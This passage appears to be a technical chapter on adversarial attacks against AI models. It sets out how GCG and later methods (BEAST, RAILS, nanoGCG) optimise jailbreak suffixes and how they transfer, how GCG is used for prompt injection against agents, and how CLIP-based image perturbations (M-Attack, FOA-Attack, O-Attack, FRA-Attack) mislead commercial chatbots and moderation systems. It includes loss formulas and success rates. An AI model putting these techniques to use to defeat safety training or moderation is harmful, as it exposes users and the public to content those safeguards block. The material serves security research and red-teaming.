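A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Models like Llama, Meta's open-weight family, have about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary by the same researchers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers, just as for pixels. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack a model by adjusting the numbers freely, but the adjusted numbers no longer match any token, so an attacker can't type them into a chat window.

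The attacker therefore has to choose whole tokens, and a suffix of only ten tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible versions.

Most earlier researchers had also set themselves a harder task: attacking programs that classify text, such as those that decide whether a review is favourable. An attack on such a program has to preserve the meaning of the text, because a review full of gibberish has no correct label. A chatbot should refuse a dangerous request whatever comes after it, so an attacker can add any text. Zou and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why nobody had found their attack sooner, even though they built it mostly from known techniques.

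### Shortlisting words and testing them

GCG needs a loss, so the attacker picks an agreeable opening for the chatbot's answer and measures how unlikely the model is to produce it:

L(s) = −log p(t | r + s)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix and t is the opening. The loss is about 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of 0.1%, and about 0.7 if the probability is 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know the full answer, because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. But the opening has to mention the request, or the search might find a suffix that makes the model do something else.

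To get a gradient, GCG treats each position in the suffix as a row of 32,000 switches, with the current token's switch at 1 and all the others at 0. The gradient gives a number g for every switch. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is then

change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. For ten tokens that is 320,000 replacements, far too many to try one by one. The estimates are crude because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. It runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the replacement that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

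Suppose the gradient predicts that three replacements will change the loss by −0.9, −0.7 and −0.6, but running the model with each one gives changes of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. GCG chooses the third because it uses the measured changes, while an attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose the first and make the suffix worse.

An older method, AutoPrompt, also tested a shortlist, but it picked one position before each step and considered replacements only there. GCG considers every position at once. This small change greatly raised the success rate when Zou and colleagues tried to make models output exact harmful sentences. On Vicuna, an open chatbot, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%.

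The researchers also looked for one suffix that would work for many requests by minimizing the total loss over 25 requests. The resulting suffix for Llama 2 also worked on 84% of 100 new requests. Minimizing the total loss over several models makes a suffix more likely to work on other models too.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and another on Vicuna and Guanaco together, a second open chatbot. They sent 388 harmful requests to five closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

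| Target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column allows up to four tries per request, one with each of three suffixes and one with all three joined together. PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because the researchers checked eight of its answers each time and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

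The 2023 scoring may also have overstated the attack's success. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes it as a text-matching test, a common method that counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG had a 93.3% success rate on a very small open model under this kind of test, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

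As Zou and colleagues continued to optimize a suffix, its success on closed models rose for the first half of the run and then fell, probably because it had begun to exploit quirks of the surrogates. One of the researchers got nearly all the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 to work by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each one.

### Did imitation of ChatGPT explain the transfer?

Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues guessed that this was why their suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models and badly on Claude 2. Research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer better to a model when they are developed on a copy trained on its outputs than on an unrelated model. If the guess was right, the attacks did poorly on Claude 2 because the attackers lacked a good surrogate for it, and the low figure is not evidence that the model was robust.

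Their results only partly support the guess. The suffix from Vicuna did no better on GPT-3.5, the model Vicuna imitated, than on GPT-4. It did almost as well on PaLM 2, though PaLM 2 gave eight answers, which helped the attack. Claude had another form of protection, since its chat website seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

The researchers proposed testing the idea by training similar copies of other models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Jailbreaks always transferred better from surrogates trained on the target's answers than from the same models before training, even when the training data contained no answers to harmful requests. An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate by asking the target thousands of harmless questions, much as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind's digit reader.

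### The decision to publish

Zou and colleagues published the method in full and released their code. They argued that it was simple, that similar techniques had already appeared in print, and that any determined team would have discovered it. Because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, they thought the immediate extra harm would be small. They expected the risk to grow as companies let language models act on their own.

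The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and left complete suffixes out of their discussion of how the strings read. They expected their examples to stop working once the companies knew about them. But blocking known suffixes would not stop anyone with the code from making new ones. The researchers said it was unclear whether or how companies could fix the underlying weakness.

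The companies could also change their services without telling anyone, so Meade and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from their tests on OpenAI's models. A suffix might fail because it does not transfer, because the company has trained the model to resist it, or because a filter catches it first.

Other researchers took up the method quickly. Its creators later reported that the paper had more than 400 citations in less than a year, and many of the citing papers proposed faster or stronger versions.

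### nanoGCG

On 25 July 2024, a year after the paper, the security company Gray Swan released GCG as an installable package. Its founding team included some of GCG's inventors. Gray Swan said in its announcement, *nanoGCG* (2024), that it was making the attack "more accessible than ever" so that others could build on the method and developers could test their own systems. The licence lets anyone use and change the code.

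The original researchers had already released working code for the attack. nanoGCG reduced the work of running it to a few lines of Python for most open models in the standard format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. When someone types a suffix as ordinary text, the model may split it into different tokens from the ones the search chose. This can ruin the attack and could easily defeat a beginner, so the package discards such suffixes automatically.

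Gray Swan also added several improvements that other researchers had published. One uses a small model to throw out weak candidates before the large model tests the rest. The company measured a speed-up of up to 2.9 times, compared with 5.6 times in the paper that introduced the idea.

The user still has to supply an open model, a graphics card, the request and the opening words the answer should have. The package returns the suffix with the lowest loss, which may not work. A model can produce the desired opening and then refuse anyway, so a person or another model has to check the answers. If the real target is a closed service, the user also needs access to it, and the suffix may not transfer.

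Others have since adapted the package. PyPI's *recent updates for nanogcg-redteam* (2025) page lists a December 2025 version for security testers who work on deployed systems. AI agents have also begun to write successors to GCG.

### An attack in one minute

Computing time was another obstacle. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours to optimize each suffix on 25 requests. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, a method that could often jailbreak a small open model in a minute.

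BEAST builds a suffix from left to right without computing gradients. It keeps a handful of unfinished suffixes, gets likely next tokens from the model, and appends each token to each suffix. It then scores all the results with a loss much like GCG's and keeps the best few.

BEAST jailbroke Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version 89% of the time with one minute per request on a single graphics card. Sadasivan and colleagues compared this with AutoDAN-2, a gradient-based attack that tries to produce readable text and took more than an hour to reach 70%. BEAST's advantage over GCG, a different method, almost disappeared on this model after a second minute. GCG reached 58% in one minute and 92% in two, compared with BEAST's 96% in two.

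Vicuna was also easy to attack. Against the more carefully trained Llama 2, BEAST succeeded only 9% of the time in one minute and GCG 1%. These rates count an attack as successful if any of five answers lacked a refusal phrase, though human reviewers who checked 50 of the Vicuna answers agreed with the automatic scoring on nearly all of them.

BEAST's suffixes also read more naturally than GCG's, because it picks tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. A company can filter out text that a language model scores as too improbable, which catches much of GCG's gibberish. With such a filter in place, BEAST still succeeded 70% of the time.

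Later attacks on harder tasks took much longer. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG for prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. One run against a small open model took about 1.5 hours on a powerful data-centre card, and finding a single text that would work across many tasks took almost 22 hours.

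### How much the gradient contributes

BEAST was an early sign that attacks on text models can work without gradients, and later work supports this. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduced RAILS, which replaces tokens at random and keeps whichever change gives the lowest loss. With the same computing budget as GCG, the simplest form of RAILS succeeded 42% of the time against Llama 2, compared with 45% for GCG, a difference within the margin of error.

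The researchers then improved RAILS without adding gradients. GCG's loss averages over all the words of the desired opening, so a suffix can score well by making the later words likely even when the model gets the first one wrong. RAILS adds a heavy penalty as soon as the model departs from the opening. It also saves varied suffixes from throughout the search instead of only the one with the lowest loss. These changes, along with several tries per request, raised its success rate to 80%.

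Hofer and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution more directly. They ran GCG twice with the same settings, once with shortlists from the gradient and once with random ones. Random choices succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided choices about 25%.

In the pixel example, by contrast, random changes had only a hundredth of the effect of gradient-guided ones. Someone attacking a text model makes a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones and has to test them either way, so a good shortlist helps less.

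Gradient-free attacks such as BEAST and RAILS still need a surrogate. They rely on the model's exact probabilities for each next token, which an attacker can get from any open-weight model but not from a service that returns only text. The lack of gradients does make it easier to use several surrogates at once. GCG can directly combine gradients only from models with the same token list, whereas RAILS can score the same text on any mixture of models. When Nurlanov and colleagues added models with different token lists, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%.

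A company therefore gains little if it publishes a model in a form that blocks gradients but still shows token probabilities.

### Does one suffix work everywhere?

The 2023 paper led many people to believe that a single suffix could jailbreak almost any chatbot. Meade and colleagues tested this by rerunning GCG on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and trying the new suffixes on a range of open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, the average gain was zero.

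GCG's success depended heavily on the method of safety training. Vicuna and Guanaco had been trained mainly to imitate examples of good answers. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had also been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, and GCG was often ineffective against them even with access to their weights. Suffixes optimized directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2.

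Reusing an old suffix is even riskier. One research team tried existing GCG suffixes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and succeeded only about 3% of the time, although the 2023 paper had reported very high success rates for Vicuna. The team later traced the problem to its reliance on transfer. When it optimized a new suffix for each request, GCG performed about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

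*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* seems to contradict Meade and colleagues. It reports that a suffix optimized on one model for a single request can work on many other requests and on other models. Of 50 suffixes optimized on Llama 2, the best jailbroke that model on 92% of all requests, and others jailbroke Vicuna on 56% and GPT-3.5 on 50%.

The two results are compatible, because Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes while the later paper picked the best of 50. If each suffix had a 5% chance of transferring, independently of the others, a typical one would fail, but the chance that at least one of 50 worked would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An attacker needs only one working suffix but has to try many on the target to find it, and the company can notice those attempts.

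The same paper also changed the loss to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, instead of only encouraging an agreeable opening. This raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to more than 56%. The suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 86% of the time, to GPT-4 36% and to GPT-4o 22%.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why this works. They recorded the numbers inside a model as it read harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, along which the model's internal numbers move when it is going to refuse. The effect of a suffix is

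push = a·v − a′·v

where a is the model's internal state for the plain request and a′ is its state with the suffix added. A large push moves the model away from refusal. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and found that those with a stronger push were more likely to work on other requests and other models. Requests that barely triggered refusal in the first place were easier to jailbreak. How similar two requests were in meaning said little about whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

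Suffixes optimized on a version of Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. An attacker should therefore do better with a well-defended surrogate model, if they can break it at all.

### Results on newer services

GPT-3.5 has remained unusually easy to attack, so an average that includes it can be misleading. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a successor to GCG, reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix from Vicuna but had low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. RAILS did better on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 51.2% compared with 12.5% for GCG, though it could try 20 prompts per request.

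In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared GCG suffixes with plain requests. They gave both methods 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as successful if any try worked.

| Target | Plain request | With GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did no better than simply asking 15 times, and the difference of three requests could easily be chance. In trial runs on the newest closed models, nearly all of the attacks Luo and Han tried failed, so they left those models out of the main comparison.

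GCG failed on Claude Sonnet 4, but an attack that hides the request inside a hand-written format succeeded on 60% of requests with 36 tries. The same attack succeeded on 98% of requests for GPT-4o, and it needs no surrogate model or graphics card. This fits the argument Zou and colleagues made for publishing, that GCG would add little to the harm people could already do with hand-written jailbreaks.

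For prompt injection, Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on a small open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba and tried them on other models. Fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%. They had more success with a method in which one language model writes readable instructions and revises them based on the target's responses. Against GPT-5, this method succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but its most effective form worked at least once on 30% of the tasks.

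*JailBound* (2026) reports much higher transfer with its method of optimizing prompts on a Qwen model. Its average success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are for jailbreaks, which need only produce a harmful answer, whereas Hofer and colleagues required an agent to carry out a specific action. The *JailBound* results suggest that prompts optimized on open models could still transfer to leading services of late 2025, even though GCG suffixes mostly no longer did.

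Services built on open-weight models are more exposed. The GCG texts that failed on GPT-5 still worked on larger Qwen models between 22% and 36% of the time. Even an attacker who optimizes on the exact model a company uses may fail. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on only 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code. They used a small computing budget, though, and an attacker could run the search for much longer.

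## Public image models used against commercial AI services

Gibberish suffixes have mostly stopped transferring to leading chatbots, but altered pictures still work on them. These attacks usually aim to make a model describe something that isn't in the picture, such as sheep where a person would see a motorboat, which is a more modest goal than a jailbreak. Attackers can prepare the pictures on CLIP, a free model that OpenAI released in 2021, without sending anything to the service they want to fool.

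### A shared space for pictures and captions

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. A photograph of a dog therefore gets a list similar to those for other photographs of dogs and for the words "a dog".

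Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, x, chooses a target picture, x_t, that shows what the service should report, and solves

maximize over δ: average over encoders of cos( f(x + δ), f(x_t) ), changing no pixel by more than ε

Here f is an image encoder, δ is the change to the picture and ε is the maximum size of that change. Glaze does almost the same calculation to protect artists.

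Suppose the encoder turned each picture into a list of only two numbers. A photograph of a butterfly is (1, 0) and a photograph of a man in bed with his cats is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. The attacker adjusts the butterfly's pixels until the encoder outputs (0.6, 0.8). The altered picture now has a similarity of 0.8 to the man with his cats and only 0.6 to the original butterfly, though people still see a butterfly.

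Chatbots that accept pictures typically use an image encoder to turn each picture into numbers for the language model. Some open models use CLIP for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the encoders in their current chatbots, but any encoder that captures what pictures show must distinguish butterflies from cats, and it may well rely on many of the same patterns as CLIP. A picture altered to be closer to cats in CLIP's space will therefore often be closer to cats in the service's space too. The attacker does not need the queries that Chistyakova and Pautov use to train a copy of the target.

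### M-Attack and FOA-Attack

Early attempts had limited success. In 2023, one research team misled Google's chatbot Bard with 22% of its pictures. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined why such attacks failed on later services. The pixel changes resembled uniform noise, which affected the models without suggesting anything definite, and the chatbots often gave vague descriptions with words like "blurry" or "abstract".

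M-Attack adds a simple step before each adjustment. It cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it to full size, then adjusts that part to bring it closer to the target. Because the parts overlap, recognisable pieces of the target build up across the picture. M-Attack uses three public versions of CLIP as surrogates, two from OpenAI and a larger one from the non-profit group LAION.

Without the cropping, the altered pictures came closest to the target in the surrogates' space but fooled the commercial models least often. The extra closeness probably came from quirks of the surrogates, as with text suffixes optimized for too long.

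M-Attack succeeded with 95% of pictures on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge compared each service's description of the altered picture with its description of the target, and Li and colleagues counted a similarity above 0.3 as success. Later studies use a threshold of 0.5, so their results are not comparable with M-Attack's headline figure of "over 90%". On a much stricter test that required the description to match every keyword for the target picture, M-Attack succeeded only 13% of the time on GPT-4o.

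FOA-Attack followed two months later. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, pointed out that CLIP's encoder divides a picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each, as well as one for the whole picture. Earlier attacks had matched only the list for the whole picture. FOA-Attack also sorts the patches into groups and matches the groups in the altered picture with those in the target:

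cost = sum over a and b of π_ab · (1 − cos(u_a, v_b))

Here u_a is a group of patches in the altered picture, v_b is a group in the target, and π_ab is the share of group a that the method assigns to group b. The method finds the assignment with roughly the lowest total cost, then changes the pixels to lower that cost further. It also gives more weight to the surrogate on which the attack is progressing most slowly, so that the picture doesn't fool only the easiest one.

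### O-Attack

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) more than doubled M-Attack's success rate with the same three surrogates. Earlier attacks relied on the encoder's final output. An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, so the researchers ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two versions of CLIP and two open chatbots and compared how the layers arranged the photographs in relation to each other. CLIP arranged the pictures and their captions similarly across several late layers. The closest match between CLIP and one of the chatbots was also between layers before the last.

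O-Attack therefore moves the picture towards the target at several late layers at once. It uses captions too, pulling the picture towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the original. At each step it randomly switches off small parts of the encoders, which has much the same effect as using a slightly different surrogate every time. Finally, it favours changes that work consistently:

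minimize over δ: −(average similarity) + λ · (variance of the similarity)

The average and variance are taken over all the surrogates and several random crops of the picture, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets. Suppose one version of the picture has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to the target on the three surrogates, and another has 0.7 on each. Both average 0.7, but the variance is 0.08 for the first and zero for the second, so O-Attack ranks the second higher. A picture that works on all three surrogates is more likely to work on a fourth model the attacker has never tried.

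Nie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures on 24 models, including ten they class as leading commercial models. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. The table gives the success rates on those ten models.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
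| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 26.5% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

The label "commercial" is loose, because at least four of the ten models (Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiMo) are open-weight and several others are the lighter, cheaper versions in their families. The study's main results name Grok 4.3, but its list of tested models has Grok 4.1 Fast instead. O-Attack's average on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models alone was about 81%, so the open models did not inflate the overall average.

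The attacks in all three columns used the same surrogate model files, so the gains came entirely from better methods. Someone who had downloaded the three versions of CLIP for M-Attack in early 2025 needed only new code to run O-Attack.

Much of the improvement came before O-Attack. M-Attack-V2, an early-2026 successor to M-Attack, had an average success rate of 65.5% across the ten models, using four versions of CLIP as surrogates. O-Attack beat it by 11.6 percentage points with three surrogates. A reduced version of O-Attack that kept little more than the consistency rule succeeded 59.8% of the time on six of the ten models, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack and 81.4% for the full O-Attack.

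On the other 14 models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%. Its highest score was 95.5%, on LLaVA 1.6, an older open chatbot, and its lowest was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0 Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Earlier attacks had done even worse on Seed, with FOA-Attack at 16.3%. Nie and colleagues don't explain why Seed is harder to fool.

### What counts as a success

Nie and colleagues counted a similarity above 0.5 as a success. They instructed the judge to ignore small differences and to give between 0.5 and 0.7 to two descriptions of the same subject when one leaves out details. An answer can therefore pass even if it gets much of the scene wrong. In one example, the original picture showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. GPT-5.4's description had three sheep peeking out of a trailer, and Claude's had them in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Seed's description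 of another picture included the words "distorted" and "glitched" but still mentioned the boats from the target.

Success rates fell as the researchers raised the threshold, and were close to zero for many models at the strictest settings. The attack is good at changing the main subject of a description but much less reliable at producing an exact description.

Two older methods, AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, averaged 2.1% and 0.6% on the same ten models. These low rates show that the judge did not pass every picture with noise in it. They also show how quickly a published attack can become nearly useless. In Li and colleagues' tests in early 2025, AnyAttack had succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o, though those tests' lower threshold accounts for some of the difference.

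A wrong description matters more if it affects what the service does next. Nie and colleagues also altered pictures that came with questions, and the average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a test of image moderation, two leading models detected about 71% of unsafe pictures before the attack and about 5% after it.

The researchers reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models through one interface. Consumer apps and moderation systems may have further checks, which the study did not test.

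### Smaller changes to the picture

O-Attack's success rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Across six of the commercial models, it succeeded 47.7% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, 67.3% at 12 steps and 81.4% at 16. M-Attack's rates at the same budgets were 12.2%, 29.7% and 39.7%, so O-Attack succeeded more often at 8 steps than M-Attack did at 16.

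The tighter limit reduced attack success far more on some models than on others. O-Attack's success rate fell from 79.7% at 16 steps to 25% at 8 on Kimi K2.5, but only from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4. The rates for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from fewer than 1,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues warned that a change of 16 steps may spoil a picture for every model. That is less of a concern here, because damage alone would not make a model describe a photograph of a butterfly as a man in bed with cats. But their stricter limit of 4 steps would probably stop many of these attacks. At that limit, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 26% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1% of the time, even with the lower threshold of 0.3. Nie and colleagues did not test O-Attack below 8 steps.

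### Longer reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning and found that more reasoning before answering did not consistently protect them from attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, though a difference of that size could be chance.

Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2025, when M-Attack fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 94% of the time. They suggested that reasoning models have image encoders similar to those of their ordinary counterparts and reason only in text. Reasoning would then not correct the encoder's errors, and a model whose encoder had mistaken a butterfly for cats would reason about cats.

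### FRA-Attack

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced FRA-Attack, another attack with the same three surrogates, four months before O-Attack. It separates the encoder's patch data into slow variations, which carry the general layout, and fast ones, which carry details such as edges and textures. FRA-Attack matches the fast variations to those of the target, because the list for the whole picture already covers the layout.

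It treats the gradient in the opposite way. The fast variations in a gradient tend to reflect quirks of the surrogate, so FRA-Attack weakens them before changing the pixels. It multiplies each component by

(1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the slowest variation to 1 for the fastest and p sets the strength of the filter. With p = 1, a component halfway up the range keeps half its size and the fastest disappears.

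Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models, also using 1,000 pairs of pictures, a budget of 16 steps and a threshold of 0.5. Six of their targets also appear in the O-Attack study, and both studies ran FOA-Attack, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Target | FOA-Attack, May study | FRA-Attack | FOA-Attack, September study | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 44.5% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
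| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.2% | 72.9% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.6% | 69.0% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 67.7% | 87.1% | 58.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.3% | 80.6% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 41.7% | 57.3% | 64.5% | 88.4% |

The two studies' success rates for FOA-Attack differed by about 23 points on Llama 3.2 and by up to 10 points on the other models, so small gaps between O-Attack and FRA-Attack are weak evidence that either is better. O-Attack improved on FOA-Attack by more than FRA-Attack did on all six targets, but by much more only on GPT-5.4.

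The May study agrees with the September one on other points. Four older attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time on the closed models, and reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on each of three models. FRA-Attack had its lowest success rate, 28.0%, on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. But the older attacks scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma, so some of that 28% may not be due to the attack.

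The studies differ on how many surrogates an attacker needs. FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini when Yuan and colleagues used only one surrogate, a small version of CLIP. O-Attack still averaged 60.0% across six models with a single surrogate, so it seems to depend less on having several, though the choice of surrogate may explain part of the gap.

### Tests on newer models

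CLIP remains useful as a surrogate for attacking new chatbots. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extended FOA-Attack and tested the new version on five recent commercial models in August 2026. The attack succeeded 75.6% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. It added two other public models, DINOv2 and a small version of InternVL3, to the three CLIP surrogates, so these results are not a direct test of CLIP alone.

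The attack's most effective addition was to make copies of the picture at every step, with different brightness and colour balance, and look for a change that works on all of them. Without this, success on six slightly older commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. That test used only 100 pairs of pictures. With 1,000 pairs, the full attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, which is 10.5 percentage points lower. Other results in this field that come from 100 pairs could easily be off by as much.

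None of these studies covers the models that the leading companies released in the autumn of 2026. The August results make it likely that attacks still transfer to these models to some extent, but they aren't enough to predict the rate, because M-Attack's success in early 2025 ranged from 29% to 95% even among models of the same period.

### What the attacker still needs

CLIP gives attackers a ready-made surrogate, and the code for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack is public. The attacker needs the two pictures, a way to submit the result and the skill to run research software, which usually takes more work than using an installable package such as nanoGCG. O-Attack needs about four minutes per picture on a single high-end gaming card. A faster version takes about a minute and a half and succeeded 71.7% of the time on six models.

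An attacker can easily check the result with a chatbot by uploading the picture and asking for a description. Checking is harder with a filter that gives no reasons for its decisions.

Other researchers took up the method within months. FOA-Attack, which keeps one of M-Attack's settings and is compared with it in the FOA-Attack paper, appeared two months after M-Attack. Much less is recorded about how companies responded. The O-Attack study's ethics statement recommends testing systems only with permission and mentions no contact with the companies. Proofpoint could advise its customers to remove the header that leaked its scores, but OpenAI cannot recall the copies of CLIP that people have already downloaded.

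### Robust models as surrogates

The versions of CLIP used in these attacks had ordinary training. Adversarial training is a defence, but it might also make a surrogate more useful to an attacker. Awad and colleagues found this effect, especially against targets that also had adversarial training.

To find out why, Awad and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced each model. For a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background, while an adversarially trained network of the same design relied on the head, body and legs. Different networks may pick up different textures, but most have to recognise the bird's shape, so an attack that disrupts the shape should transfer more widely.

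The effect appeared within and between two main families of network, convolutional networks and transformers. It was strongest when both surrogate and target were adversarially trained convolutional networks, with the target's accuracy falling to 9%. The surrogates were small and the targets large, so an attacker would not need a surrogate as big as the target. Ordinary surrogates could also work well if the target had a closely related design, but attackers usually don't know the design of a commercial service.

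These experiments used image classifiers, and any wrong label counted as a success. Making a chatbot describe a chosen scene is harder. The advantage was also much smaller against targets with ordinary training. Companies rarely say whether they use adversarial training, so an attacker could not know how large an advantage to expect.

The best evidence from commercial services comes from Fawkes, whose cloaks worked much better against Amazon's service and Face++ when the surrogate model was adversarially trained. The test covered only one person, and Fawkes alters the pictures a service stores rather than the ones submitted for identification. Still, the result suggests that the effect is not limited to laboratory classifiers.

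Publishing a robust model may therefore help attackers as well as people who want a model that is hard to fool. Awad and colleagues released all their own models, and recommend that robustness tests also measure how well attacks prepared on a model transfer to others. For chatbots, the obvious experiment is to run O-Attack with adversarially trained versions of CLIP to see whether its success rate rises.

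## AI agents that write attack algorithms

Human researchers took about a year and a half to get from M-Attack to O-Attack. AI agents can now do some of that work. A library like Foolbox saves its user from programming an existing attack, while an agent can write a new one, run it and use the result to improve it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that operates a library of attacks. The agent takes a request in plain language, chooses from more than 45 attacks that people had already devised, runs them and reports the results. It covers both altered images and jailbreaks. Older libraries left users to choose the right attack for a model themselves. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, who copied Proofpoint's mail filter in 2019, now work at Dreadnode, the security company that makes the agent. In Dreadnode's demonstration, the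 agent had a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, without anyone writing code. The researchers say that it cuts weeks of work to hours, though they are describing their own product.

### Breaking published defences

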